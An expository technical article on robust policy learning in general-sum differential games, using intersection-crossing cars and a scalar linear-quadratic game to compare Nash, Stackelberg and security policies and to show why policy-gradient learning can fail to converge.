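# Learning Robust Policies Against Adversarial and Strategic Opponents in General-Sum Differential Games

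## What a differential game is and what counts as a solution

A differential game is a mathematical model of a contest in continuous time. Several players each control some of the inputs to a system governed by a differential equation, and each player tries to keep its own cost low. The formal theory began in the 1950s with pursuit problems of military interest. Economists have since used it to study competition between firms, and engineers have applied it to missile guidance, robots and traffic. In a general-sum game, the players' costs are neither identical nor exactly opposed, so their interests conflict only in part.

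A player in such a game needs a policy, a rule that gives its control at each state and time. In all but the simplest games, nobody can write this rule by hand, so designers have computers learn it from simulated play or from records of how others behave. The learned policy depends on some assumption about the other players, and it is robust if it still does tolerably well when that assumption is wrong. The ego player is the player whose policy the designer is choosing. Its opponent may be strategic, pursuing its own goal and taking the ego player's behaviour into account, or adversarial, modelled by the designer as trying to make the ego player fail.

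### Two cars at a crossing

Suppose two cars approach a crossing on perpendicular roads with no traffic light. *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats this as the representative case for interactive driving because the cars' paths conflict and each driver has incomplete information about what the other intends.

The state $x$ of the game consists here of four numbers: the position $p_i$ and the speed $v_i$ of each car along its road. Starr (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, defines a state as all the information needed to predict the system's future once the future inputs are known. The inputs, or controls, are the two accelerations $u_1$ and $u_2$. The dynamics are $\dot p_i = v_i$ and $\dot v_i = u_i$, or in general

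$$\dot x = f(x, u_1, u_2, t).$$

Player $i$ wants to minimise a total cost, which Starr and Ho (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, write for any number of players in the form

$$J_i = K_i(x(T)) + \int_0^T L_i(x, u_1, u_2, t)\,dt .$$

The running cost $L_i$ accumulates throughout the game. It might penalise harsh braking, driving below the desired speed and, heavily, being in the crossing at the same time as the other car. The terminal cost $K_i$ is added once, at the end, and might be proportional to the road still left to cover. The horizon $T$ is the length of the game, perhaps ten seconds. The players in this example are linked through their costs, since the penalty for a near-collision depends on both cars' positions. The dynamics do not link them, because neither driver's pedal moves the other car.

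If $J_2 = -J_1$, the game is zero-sum, and whatever one player gains the other loses. The best-known example is the homicidal chauffeur, in which the driver of a fast car with a wide turning circle tries to run down a slow pedestrian who can turn on the spot. The problem is to find when the driver can force a capture and when the pedestrian can escape for ever. Rufus Isaacs posed it in 1951 at the RAND Corporation. Breitner (2003), in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, finds the basic ideas of the zero-sum theory sketched in Isaacs's first RAND paper, *Games of Pursuit*, of November 1951. Isaacs (1954) then worked on the mathematical definition of the game in *Differential Games II*. Hardly anyone outside RAND could read this work until 1965, when Isaacs published a book based on four research memoranda from the winter of 1954–55.

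The crossing is a different sort of problem because both drivers lose if they collide or if they sit facing each other at the line. Starr, then at Harvard and interested mainly in economic competition, objected that a zero-sum game leaves no room for mutual interest, which rules out most realistic rivalry. By 1969 almost nothing had appeared on the general-sum case. J. H. Case had extended some of Isaacs's results to it in a technical report, and Starr knew of no journal articles except two based on his own work. He and his supervisor, Yu-Chi Ho, found that even before any calculation starts, it is no longer obvious what a solution to the more general game should be.

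### Nash, Stackelberg and security

A simplified version of the crossing shows the difficulty. Each driver chooses once, either to go or to wait. Costs are measured in seconds of delay, and a collision counts as 100. Each cell lists player 1's cost first, then player 2's.

| | Player 2 goes | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes** | 100, 100 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 waits** | 3, 0 | 5, 5 |

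A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Writing $\pi_i$ for player $i$'s policy, the pair $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$J_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \le J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \le J_2(\pi_1^*, \pi_2)$$

for every alternative $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Each policy is then a best response to the other, that is, the cheapest policy while the other stays as it is. The table has two such pairs: player 1 goes and player 2 waits, or the reverse.

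Having two Nash equilibria is already a problem in a general-sum game. Starr and Ho point out that in a zero-sum game all Nash equilibria have the same cost, and each player can take its policy from a different one. At the crossing, however, if each driver follows the equilibrium it prefers, both go and they collide. A Nash policy therefore assumes that the opponent minimises a cost the ego player knows and has settled on the same equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, lists this strong rationality assumption among the main limits of Nash planning on real roads. Players could also do better than a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoners' dilemma, the only equilibrium leaves both players worse off than mutual restraint would, and Starr warns that in general-sum games some other outcome almost always has a lower cost for every player.

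The Stackelberg equilibrium breaks the tie by giving the players an order. One of them, the leader, commits to a policy first, and the follower plays a best response $B_2(\pi_1)$, which for simplicity is taken to be unique. The leader chooses with that in mind:

$$\pi_1^{S} = \arg\min_{\pi_1} J_1\big(\pi_1, B_2(\pi_1)\big), \qquad B_2(\pi_1) = \arg\min_{\pi_2} J_2(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

If player 1 leads at the crossing, it goes, player 2 waits, and the costs are 0 and 3. In a zero-sum game no player can gain by disclosing its strategy in advance, but here player 1 gains three seconds by doing so. Basar and Olsder (1980) trace the idea from Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 work on static competition in economics to control theory, where Chen and Cruz in 1972 and Simaan and Cruz in 1973 gave it a dynamic form.

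In a Stackelberg game, the leader must know the follower's cost function, while the follower must know the policy the leader has committed to but not the leader's cost function (Cruz, 1975, *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*). According to *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving*, the planner's main modelling challenge is to capture the follower's intentions and reaction delay. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) observes that in practice the leader does not always know the follower's best response. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (2025) argues that the Stackelberg format gives one player an unfair advantage, and that in traffic it can produce an overly aggressive leader surrounded by overly cautious followers.

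A subtler weakness is that the leader may later want to abandon its announced plan. Suppose a driver commits to accelerating hard all the way to the crossing, to make the other brake early. Once the other has braked, hard acceleration serves no purpose and the leader would rather ease off. Cruz notes that a leader free to revise its plan during the game will generally do so, which makes the announcement unbelievable from the start. He describes a remedy in which the leader's problem is solved afresh at every stage, working backwards from the end. This removes the leader's incentive to change its plan, but it may also remove the advantage of leading. Basar, Haurie and Ricci (1985) recall an example by Simaan and Cruz in which a leader who plans stage by stage is no better off for leading.

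A player who trusts none of these assumptions can look for a guarantee. The security policy, which Starr and Ho call the minimax strategy, has the best worst-case result over a set $\Pi_2$ of things the opponent might do:

$$\bar\pi_1 = \arg\min_{\pi_1}\ \max_{\pi_2 \in \Pi_2} J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

Player 1's cost could be as high as 100 if it goes but is at most 5 if it waits, so the security choice is to wait. The calculation doesn't use $J_2$, so it requires no theory of what the other driver wants, only a set of actions that includes whatever the other driver does. The drawback is that security policies are cautious. If both drivers follow theirs, both wait and each incurs a cost of 5, which is worse for each of them than either Nash equilibrium.

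Starr and Ho thought the approach "excessively pessimistic" for general-sum games, because an opponent with its own cost is unlikely to choose the actions that hurt the ego player most. They add that the worst-case cost is infinite in some quite ordinary games. This easily happens when the opponent's effort is unlimited and does not enter the ego player's cost. The guarantee therefore depends on $\Pi_2$, since enlarging the set covers more drivers but weakens the guarantee. In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash policy, if one exists, is also a security policy, so the ego player does not have to choose between the two.

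### Plans and policies

The definitions so far do not specify what a player can observe during the game. An open-loop plan sets a player's control for the whole game at the start, as a function of time alone. A feedback policy gives the control as a function of time and the current state, so a driver who uses one responds to the other car's current position. Cruz also describes an intermediate case, in which players see the state only at certain sampling times.

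With a single decision-maker and no disturbances, the distinction hardly matters, because running the best feedback policy forward from the starting state produces the best plan. Starr and Ho (1968), in *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, showed that this fails in general-sum games. In their counterexample, two players each choose 0 or 1, twice, and the choices determine both the next state and the costs. If the players use feedback policies, each has a cost of 4 at the Nash equilibrium. If they must fix both moves beforehand, their equilibrium costs are 3 and 2, so both do better with less information.

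The reason is that a player weighing a different first move can take the rival's second move as given under a plan, but not under a policy, where the second move depends on the state that the first one leads to. In continuous time the same effect appears as one extra term. Let $\lambda_1$ be the sensitivity of player 1's remaining cost to a small change in the state, and let $H_1 = L_1 + \lambda_1 \cdot f$, a quantity called the Hamiltonian, which adds the cost incurred now to the effect of the current motion on cost later. Along a feedback Nash equilibrium

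$$\dot\lambda_1 = -\frac{\partial H_1}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial H_1}{\partial u_2}\,\frac{\partial \pi_2}{\partial x}.$$

The last term is the other player's reaction. If player 1 brakes a little, the state changes, and player 2 sees the change and may speed up, which alters player 1's cost. Under open-loop plans the term vanishes because $\pi_2$ does not depend on the state. It also vanishes in a two-player zero-sum game, because player 2 has already chosen $u_2$ so that $\partial H_2/\partial u_2 = 0$, and since $H_1 = -H_2$, the factor $\partial H_1/\partial u_2$ is zero too. Neither reason applies at a general-sum crossing.

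Gupta, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *More Information is Not Always Better*, extended the zero-sum part of this contrast to two-player games in discrete time with nonlinear dynamics and irregular costs, where solvers can find only local equilibria. They proved that the path of a local feedback equilibrium also meets the first-order conditions for a local open-loop equilibrium, and vice versa. For general-sum games, they repeated the older finding that the two kinds of equilibrium often differ greatly.

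Open-loop equilibria remain popular because they are easier to compute. For games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, *Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (2026) explains that finding an open-loop equilibrium among $N$ players requires solving $N$ optimisation problems, whereas finding a feedback equilibrium requires solving a nested series of equilibrium problems, one at every time step. However, feedback policies can express behaviour that open-loop plans cannot, such as the delayed commitment that Gupta and colleagues mention, where a driver waits to see what the other does before settling who goes first. In the definition used by *Quantitative comparison of closed- and open-loop linear-quadratic $N$-player differential games* (2026), feedback policies must also remain a Nash equilibrium in the game that starts from any state at any time. If a gust of wind or a moment's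 inattention moves the cars off the expected path, the policies are still an equilibrium from the new state, whereas an open-loop equilibrium applies only to the starting state it was computed from.

### One equation for each player

Feedback equilibria come from value functions. Let $V_1(x,t)$ be the cost that player 1 still has to pay from state $x$ at time $t$ when both players follow their equilibrium policies. Over a short interval $dt$, player 1 pays the running cost and then faces the value of wherever the system has moved. With player 2's policy held fixed, player 1 picks the control that makes the sum smallest:

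$$V_1(x,t) = \min_{u_1}\big\{ L_1\,dt + V_1(x + f\,dt,\ t + dt) \big\}.$$

For small $dt$ the last term is roughly $V_1 + \frac{\partial V_1}{\partial t}dt + \nabla V_1 \cdot f\,dt$, where $\nabla V_1$ collects the slopes of $V_1$ in each state variable. Cancelling $V_1$ on both sides and dividing by $dt$ leaves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Player 2's reasoning is the same, so the game has two of them:

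$$-\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial t} = \min_{u_1}\big\{ L_1(x,u_1,\pi_2,t) + \nabla V_1 \cdot f(x,u_1,\pi_2,t) \big\},$$

$$-\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial t} = \min_{u_2}\big\{ L_2(x,\pi_1,u_2,t) + \nabla V_2 \cdot f(x,\pi_1,u_2,t) \big\}.$$

At the horizon $V_i(x,T) = K_i(x)$, and a solver works backwards from there.

The two equations must be solved together. Suppose that each driver's running cost includes $\tfrac12 r u_i^2$ as a penalty on hard acceleration and does not otherwise depend on either driver's acceleration. Minimising over $u_2$ in the second equation gives $\pi_2 = -\frac{1}{r}\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial v_2}$, so player 2 accelerates if more speed would lower its remaining cost. This policy enters player 1's equation through the other car's motion and contributes the product $-\frac{1}{r}\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial v_2}\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial v_2}$. Each player's value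 therefore depends on the slope of the other's value.

In the zero-sum case $V_2 = -V_1$, and the pair collapses into the single Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

$$-\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} = \min_{u_1}\max_{u_2}\big\{ L(x,u_1,u_2,t) + \nabla V \cdot f(x,u_1,u_2,t) \big\}.$$

Under the Isaacs condition, which requires that the order of the minimum and the maximum make no difference, this equation has exactly one solution of the appropriate kind, and that solution is the value of the game. *Set Values of Dynamic Nonzero Sum Games and Set Valued Hamiltonians* (2024) contrasts this with general-sum games, which can have several equilibria with different values, and proposes treating the value of such a game as a set.

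The coupled system can also be ill posed. In *Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games*, Bressan recalls earlier results showing that this is usually the case when the state has several dimensions. There is then no guarantee that a unique solution exists, or that a small change in the data produces only a small change in the solution. This is a concern for a designer who has only an estimate of the other driver's cost.

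When a game is solved backwards, the players in effect face a small static game at every state and instant. The whole game can be a prisoners' dilemma even if none of these small games is one. Starr and Ho showed this with a two-stage example in which neither stage is a dilemma, yet each player's total cost is 8 at the Nash equilibrium and would be 5 if they cooperated over both stages.

Even a well-posed system may be too large to solve numerically. The standard method stores the value function on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Richard Bellman called this the curse of dimensionality. With 100 grid points per variable, the four-variable crossing needs $100^4 = 10^8$ points for each player at each time step. A third car raises that to $10^{12}$. Letting two cars steer, so that each has two position coordinates, a heading and a speed,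 raises it to $10^{16}$. Adding players also causes a separate problem. *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* notes that finding a Nash equilibrium by tabulating every combination of choices requires a table that grows exponentially with the number of robots. Games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs don't need a grid, because their value functions reduce to a few matrices. For most other games of realistic size, researchers approximate the solution, often with neural networks.

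### Opponents who do not fit the assumptions

All of this takes the other player's cost function as known. On the road it usually is not, and *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) starts from exactly that point: each agent knows only its own objective, so a robot that wants to compute a Nash equilibrium must first infer everybody else's. Game theorists handle this with types. A type $\theta$ is a private characteristic of a player, such as aggressiveness or destination, that fixes its cost function. The ego player holds a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability distribution over the possible types, and revises it by Bayes' rule whenever the other player acts:

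$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \frac{P(u_2 \mid x, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(u_2 \mid x, \theta')\, b(\theta')} .$$

Suppose player 1 thinks the other driver is equally likely to be aggressive or courteous, and an aggressive driver holds speed on the approach with probability 0.9 and a courteous one with probability 0.3. If the other car holds its speed, player 1's probability that its driver is aggressive rises from 0.5 to 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) describes unsignalised intersections in these terms, where drivers read one another by who hesitates and who creeps forward.

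An opponent with unknown aims is the least serious problem if its type stays fixed and it does not try to mislead. The other player can then narrow its belief about the opponent by observing it, though perhaps too late, since a crossing lasts only seconds. A more accurate belief may not always help, either. *When the Correct Model Fails* studies a leader that updates its belief about the follower during a single game, and disputes the common assumption that the true belief always gives the leader the lowest cost.

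An opponent that adapts is harder to model, because its behaviour depends on the ego player's policy. A feedback equilibrium covers reactions within one encounter, but not a driver who learns over many encounters that a certain make of car always waits. In the table, the best response to a player who waits is to go, so the cautious car ends up with a cost of 3 every time and the other driver with a cost of 0. Records of how people drove before they learned this would not have been enough to predict it.

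A player can also act to mislead the other about his type. With the same probabilities, an aggressive driver who slows down early lowers player 1's estimate of the chance that he is aggressive from 0.5 to 0.125, and can accelerate once player 1 has pulled out. Player 1 applies Bayes' rule correctly but wrongly assumes that the other driver acts without regard to what player 1 will conclude. Correcting this assumption means treating the belief as a part of the state that both players influence, which adds dimensions to a problem that already has too many.

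Some opponents are outside the model, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, a car whose brakes have failed, or a cyclist whom the designer did not include among the types. Under Bayes' rule, a type that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so the belief concentrates on whichever wrong type best fits the evidence. A security policy avoids this failure because it needs no types, but its guarantee covers only opponent policies in $\Pi_2$. If the designer assumed that the other car can always brake at 6 metres per second squared, the guarantee does not hold on ice.

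## Two players steering one linear system

Pencil and paper are enough to find the Nash, Stackelberg and security policies of a small linear-quadratic game, that is, a game with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The smallest one has a single state variable $x$ and one control for each of two players:

$$\dot x = ax + u_1 + u_2, \qquad J_i = \int_0^\infty (x^2 + u_i^2)\,dt .$$

Both players want $x$ close to zero, but each wants to minimize only its own effort. If $a$ is positive, $x$ grows when neither player acts, so each would prefer that the other act to control it. *On the solution set of scalar algebraic Riccati equations* (Engwerda, 1999) describes such games as a natural framework for environmental economics and for coordinating economic policy. For example, $x$ could be the amount by which a country's debt exceeds its target, with the finance ministry and the central bank as the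 players. Robot planners also use linear-quadratic games to approximate nonlinear games locally.

### The coupled Riccati equations

Let each player use a linear policy $u_i = -k_i x$, where the gain $k_i$ sets how hard the player pushes back against a given deviation. (Nonlinear policies might support further equilibria, which the results below leave out.) The state then follows $\dot x = (a - k_1 - k_2)x$, so it shrinks at the rate $s = k_1 + k_2 - a$. If $s$ is positive, $x(t) = x_0 e^{-st}$ and the cost integral gives

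$$J_i = \frac{1 + k_i^2}{2s}\,x_0^2 .$$

If $s$ is zero or negative, the state never decays and both costs are infinite.

To find player $i$'s best response, hold $k_j$ fixed and set the derivative of $J_i$ with respect to $k_i$ to zero. This requires $2k_i s - (1 + k_i^2) = 0$, and putting in the definition of $s$ gives

$$1 + 2k_i(a - k_j) - k_i^2 = 0 .$$

There is one such equation for each player, and the pair are the coupled Riccati equations of the game. Each has one positive and one negative root, and only the positive root makes the state decay:

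$$k_i = (a - k_j) + \sqrt{(a - k_j)^2 + 1} .$$

Substituting the value function $V_i = k_i x^2$ into the Hamilton-Jacobi equations gives the same equations. A player who plays a best response therefore has a cost equal to its gain when measured in units of $x_0^2$, as all costs are from here on.

Subtracting one Riccati equation from the other gives $(k_1 - k_2)(2a - k_1 - k_2) = 0$, so at an equilibrium the gains are either equal or add up to $2a$. For $a = 1$, equal gains must satisfy $1 + 2k - 3k^2 = 0$, whose positive root is 1. Gains that add up to 2 satisfy the Riccati equations only if both are 1. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore $(1, 1)$, with a decay rate of 1 and a cost of 1.00 for each player.

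Both players would do better if they raised their gains to 1.62, which would cut each player's cost to 0.81, but either could then lower its own cost by reducing its gain. Committing to open-loop plans would also help. In the open-loop equilibrium, each player's initial effort is the same as with a gain of 1.37, and each player's cost is 0.83. The difference comes from the reaction term in the previous section, which here leads each player to leave some of the effort to the other.

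Player 1's Nash policy also depends heavily on player 2 to help stabilize the state. If player 2 does nothing, player 1's gain of 1 cancels the growth, so $\dot x = 0$ and the state stays at $x_0$. If player 2 pushes the state away from zero, however slightly, it diverges.

### The price of a guarantee and the price of leading

Suppose player 1 knows only that the opponent's gain lies between $-0.5$ and 1, where a negative gain means pushing $x$ away from zero. Player 1's cost falls as $k_2$ rises, so the worst case is always $k_2 = -0.5$. The security gain is the best response to that case, $1.5 + \sqrt{3.25} = 3.30$, and it guarantees a cost of at most 3.30.

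Against an opponent who plays the Nash gain, player 1's cost is now 1.80 instead of 1.00, while the opponent's cost drops to 0.30. An opponent who notices player 1's policy can lower its own cost further by cutting its gain to 0.21, which raises player 1's cost to 2.37. That is still within the guarantee, but the opponent now benefits from doing very little because player 1 is cautious.

A leader takes the opposite risk. Let player 1 commit to a constant gain and player 2 play its best response. The decay rate is then $\sqrt{(1-k_1)^2 + 1}$, and the leader minimises

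$$J_1 = \frac{1 + k_1^2}{2\sqrt{(1 - k_1)^2 + 1}} .$$

The derivative is zero when $(k_1 - 1)^3 = -2$, so $k_1 = 1 - \sqrt[3]{2}$, or about $-0.26$. The leader makes the shared problem slightly worse on purpose, and the follower has to respond with a gain of 2.87. The leader's cost is 0.33 and the follower's is 2.87, for a total of 3.20, compared with 2.00 at the Nash equilibrium. Once the follower has settled on a gain of 2.87, the leader can reduce its own cost to 0.25 by switching to a gain of 0.25. Cruz described this incentive to abandon an announced plan.

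The table gives player 1's cost for each of the three policies against four opponents.

| Player 1's gain | Opponent plays its best response | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 0 | Opponent plays −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | infinite | infinite |
| Security, 3.30 | 2.37 | 1.80 | 2.59 | 3.30 |
| Leader, −0.26 | 0.33 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The leader's policy has the lowest cost in the table but is also the most fragile. If the follower does not know about the commitment or does not believe it, and plays a gain of 1, the gains add up to 0.74 and the state diverges. A self-driving car that counts on a human driver to yield faces a similar risk. The security policy keeps the state decaying against any opponent gain above $-2.30$, which is well outside the assumed range, although its cost there is higher than 3.30.

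### When each player counts on the other

Let $a = 2$, so that the state grows twice as fast without control. Equal gains must satisfy $1 + 4k - 3k^2 = 0$, so each is 1.55. Gains that add up to $2a = 4$ now give a second kind of solution. Substituting $k_2 = 4 - k_1$ into player 1's equation gives $k_1^2 - 4k_1 + 1 = 0$, so the two gains are $2 + \sqrt3 = 3.73$ and $2 - \sqrt3 = 0.27$, in either order. The game therefore has three Nash equilibria: $(1.55, 1.55)$, $(3.73, 0.27)$ and $(0.27, 3.73)$.

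At the balanced equilibrium each player's cost is 1.55, for a total of 3.10. At a lopsided equilibrium, the player who stabilizes the system has a cost of 3.73 and the other 0.27, for a total of 4.00. Each player prefers the equilibrium at which the other stabilizes the system. If both therefore use a gain of 0.27, the gains add up to 0.54, less than the 2 needed to stop the growth, and the state diverges. It also diverges if one player uses 0.27 and the other expects a fair split and uses 1.55, because $0.27 + 1.55$ is still less than 2. If each believes it must stabilize the system alone and uses 3.73, each player's cost is 1.37, which is lower than at the balanced equilibrium.

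As at the crossing, the failure comes from a mismatch of equilibria, even though each player knows the other's cost function exactly.

For two players and one state variable, the continuous-time game has either one equilibrium or three, and in this example the number changes at $a = 1$. Engwerda extended the result to $n$ players, showing that there is exactly one equilibrium below some value of $a$ and always $2^n - 1$ above some higher value. He covered the subject more fully, including what happens when new players enter, in *Properties of feedback Nash equilibria in scalar LQ differential games*.

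The discrete-time version took longer because its best responses depend on the Riccati solutions in a more complicated way. In *Nash equilibria in scalar discrete-time linear quadratic games*, Salizzoni, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024) proved that two players have at most three equilibria, which can be found from the roots of a fifth-degree polynomial. In *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026) gave a method that finds all the equilibria for any number of players. Their seven-player examples had between 1 equilibrium and the maximum of 127, with the most when the players had similar costs. They also found that if players discount future costs, as reinforcement learning usually does, some equilibria have a finite cost even though the state keeps growing.

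With more state variables, a game can have infinitely many equilibria. For example, two copies of the $a = 2$ game can be combined into one game whose state is a point in the plane, with one copy for each coordinate. This game has an equilibrium in which player 1 applies most of the control along one axis and player 2 applies most of it along the other. The dynamics and costs are the same in every direction, so rotating the two axes through any angle gives another equilibrium. *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* (2025) uses such a rotation to build a game with four players, three state coordinates and infinitely many equilibria.

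A fixed end date removes much of this ambiguity. *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025) explains that in discrete time, the players' gains at each step solve a set of linear equations, and that the game has a unique feedback equilibrium if those equations have a unique solution at every step. *Asymptotic analysis of linear feedback Nash equilibria in nonzero-sum linear–quadratic differential games*, by Weeren, Schumacher and Engwerda, studies how the continuous-time solution changes as the end date moves further into the future.

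In the $a = 2$ game, the solution depends on very small differences between the players' terminal costs. If the costs are the same, the equations are symmetric, and both gains are close to 1.55 early in a long game. But if player 1 has a slightly higher terminal cost, the gap between the gains widens as the solver works backwards, by a factor of about 2.5 per unit of time while it is still small. If the game is long enough, player 1 begins with a gain close to 3.73 and does nearly all the steering.

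### Learning by gradient descent

So far the players have solved equations. A learning player usually has no equations to solve, and instead adjusts its policy a little at a time. In policy-gradient methods, each player estimates how its own cost would change with each parameter of its policy, and then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the cost. If all players do this at once, with step size $\gamma$, the gains change from one round to the next by

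$$k_i \leftarrow k_i - \gamma\,\frac{\partial J_i}{\partial k_i} .$$

Policy gradient is known to reach the optimum in linear-quadratic problems with a single player. With more than one player, the convergence guarantees depend on the class of game. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) presents three gradient methods for zero-sum games and proves that they all converge to the Nash equilibrium. *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2019) proves that players in general-sum games can fail to reach an equilibrium even when they start very close to it.

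The $a = 2$ game shows the mechanism. Near an equilibrium, a small matrix called the Jacobian describes how the two players' gradients respond to small changes in the two gains. Differentiating the cost formula twice gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/s & k_1/s^2 \\ k_2/s^2 & 1/s \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{with eigenvalues}\quad \frac1s \pm \frac{\sqrt{k_1 k_2}}{s^2} .$$

Each eigenvalue corresponds to one direction of error. Gradient descent with small steps shrinks an error in that direction if the eigenvalue is positive and enlarges it if the eigenvalue is negative. At the balanced equilibrium the eigenvalues are 2.20 and $-0.375$. The positive one applies when both gains are too high or both too low, and the players correct that error quickly. The negative one applies when one gain is slightly too high and the other slightly too low. The player with the higher gain then does better by raising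 it further, because the other player is doing less, and the other player does better by lowering its gain further. With a step size of 0.1, the gap between the gains grows by almost 4 per cent per round.

At the lopsided equilibria the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, so these equilibria attract nearby learners. Two learners that start close to a fair split will therefore drift away from it until one of them supplies almost all the control effort.

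An equilibrium with eigenvalues of both signs is a saddle. Mazumdar and colleagues proved that around any saddle in a linear-quadratic game, the starting points from which policy gradient converges to it form a set of zero volume. In the example, this set is the line $k_1 = k_2$ in the plane of gains, and a randomly chosen start has zero probability of lying on it. Smaller steps do not help, because the costs themselves push the gains away from the saddle. The result also holds when the players estimate their gradients from noisy data, provided the estimates are right on average.

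This cannot happen in a zero-sum game, where $J_2 = -J_1$. The two off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian then have opposite signs, and their effects cancel at a Nash equilibrium. In the example, more effort by either player gives the other a reason to do less, so both entries are positive and their effects reinforce each other.

Mazumdar and colleagues also proved that policy gradient can come to rest only at a Nash equilibrium, as long as the starting states vary in every direction. This makes the result worse than it first appears, because players who avoid every equilibrium have no other point at which they can stop.

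To see how common such games are, they generated games at random. Each game had two players in discrete time, two state variables and one control per player, so each player had two gains to learn. For each setting of the cost and control parameters, they sampled 1,000 matrices for the dynamics, computed a Nash equilibrium for each game by a separate method and checked whether it was a saddle. The equilibrium was a saddle in 0 to 25 per cent of the games, depending on the setting.

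That range does not directly measure how often learning fails, because the search found one equilibrium per game and did not rule out others. In some of these games the players might have settled at another equilibrium, as they do when $a = 2$. The simulations are stronger evidence of failure. In two of the sampled games, the players started within 0.25 of the equilibrium and took steps of size 0.05. Both times they moved away and ended up in a limit cycle, repeating the same loop of policies indefinitely. Different starting points led to the same loop. Averaging the policies over time did not give the equilibrium either, although it does in some simpler games.

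If a designer stops training partway around such a loop, the resulting policy is not part of any equilibrium. Its cost may look acceptable against the opponent's current policy, but that cost has no guaranteed bound once the opponent updates its policy again.

### What later work has repaired

The 2019 result concerned games with an infinite horizon. Hambly, Xu and Yang later studied general-sum games with a fixed end date and any number of players. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov $\alpha$-Potential Games* (2026) reports that they proved that natural policy gradient, a variant of policy gradient that rescales each step, converges to a Nash equilibrium from any starting point in these games. The two results are compatible because a fixed end date changes the game the players are learning.

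Another approach is to restrict the class of games. In a potential game, when one player alone changes strategy, the change in that player's cost equals the change in a single function shared by all players. Players who each reduce their own cost are therefore all reducing the same function. In an $\alpha$-potential game, the two changes may differ by up to $\alpha$. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) proves convergence for a continuous-time class of such games, in which each player has its own state and runs gradient descent independently.

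Other researchers have changed the learning rule to policy iteration, in which a player works out the long-run cost of the current policies and then switches directly to an improved policy instead of taking a small step. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024) reports that the method converged in every numerical experiment, in fewer iterations and less computing time than policy gradient. *Certified Nash Equilibrium Learning for Nonzero-Sum Jump-Diffusion Games* (2026), which covers systems subject to sudden random jumps, proves that simultaneous policy iteration converges when it starts close enough to a suitable equilibrium, and provides tests that a designer can use to check the conditions.

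Play can converge to an unbalanced equilibrium even when it starts near the balanced one. Suppose the players in the $a = 2$ game take turns playing exact best responses, and player 2 starts with a gain of 1.50, slightly below the balanced 1.55. Player 1 answers with 1.62, player 2 with 1.45, player 1 with 1.69 and player 2 with 1.36. The gains converge to 3.73 for player 1 and 0.27 for player 2. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *On Two-Player Scalar Discrete-Time Linear Quadratic Games*, found the same pattern in discrete time. When two players with identical costs have three equilibria, the balanced one is also a saddle for this procedure. In numerical tests with unequal costs, best-response play still moved away from the middle equilibrium, even though it had the lowest total cost except in borderline cases where the three were nearly the same.

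All these methods also assume that every player learns in the way the theorem requires. This assumption is reasonable when one designer trains all the policies in simulation, but much less reasonable when the opponent is a person or a machine built by someone else.

### Bounding the opponent's policy from data

Earlier methods required the players to take turns, with one holding its policy fixed while the other learned, or required everyone to follow the same adaptation rule. *A Set-Theoretic Robust Control Approach for Linear Quadratic Games with Unknown Counterparts* (Bianchin, Lefringhausen and colleagues, 2025) removes these requirements. Its method keeps the set of all opponent policies consistent with what the ego player has seen, and chooses a security policy, one that is safe against the whole set. The set shrinks as data come in.

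The dynamics are those of the worked example with vectors and matrices in place of numbers, plus a disturbance:

$$\dot x = Ax + B_1u_1 + B_2u_2 + w .$$

The ego player knows $A$, $B_1$ and its own cost function. It does not know the opponent's cost function or policy, or $B_2$, the matrix that describes how the opponent's control affects the system. The method assumes the opponent plays $u_2 = -K_2x + \tilde u_2$, where $K_2$ is its equilibrium gain and $\tilde u_2$ is its deviation from equilibrium play while it is still adapting. The effect of this deviation is added to the disturbance $w$ to give $\tilde w = w + B_2\tilde u_2$. The method assumes no probability distribution for $\tilde w$, but it requires a known, bounded set $\mathcal W$ that always contains $\tilde w$.

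At each sampling time the ego player records the state, its own control and the state's rate of change. Any part of that rate not due to the known dynamics or its own control must come from the opponent's gain or from $\tilde w$. Since $\tilde w$ lies in $\mathcal W$, every sample rules out some values of the product $B_2K_2$, which is all the ego player needs to know about the opponent.

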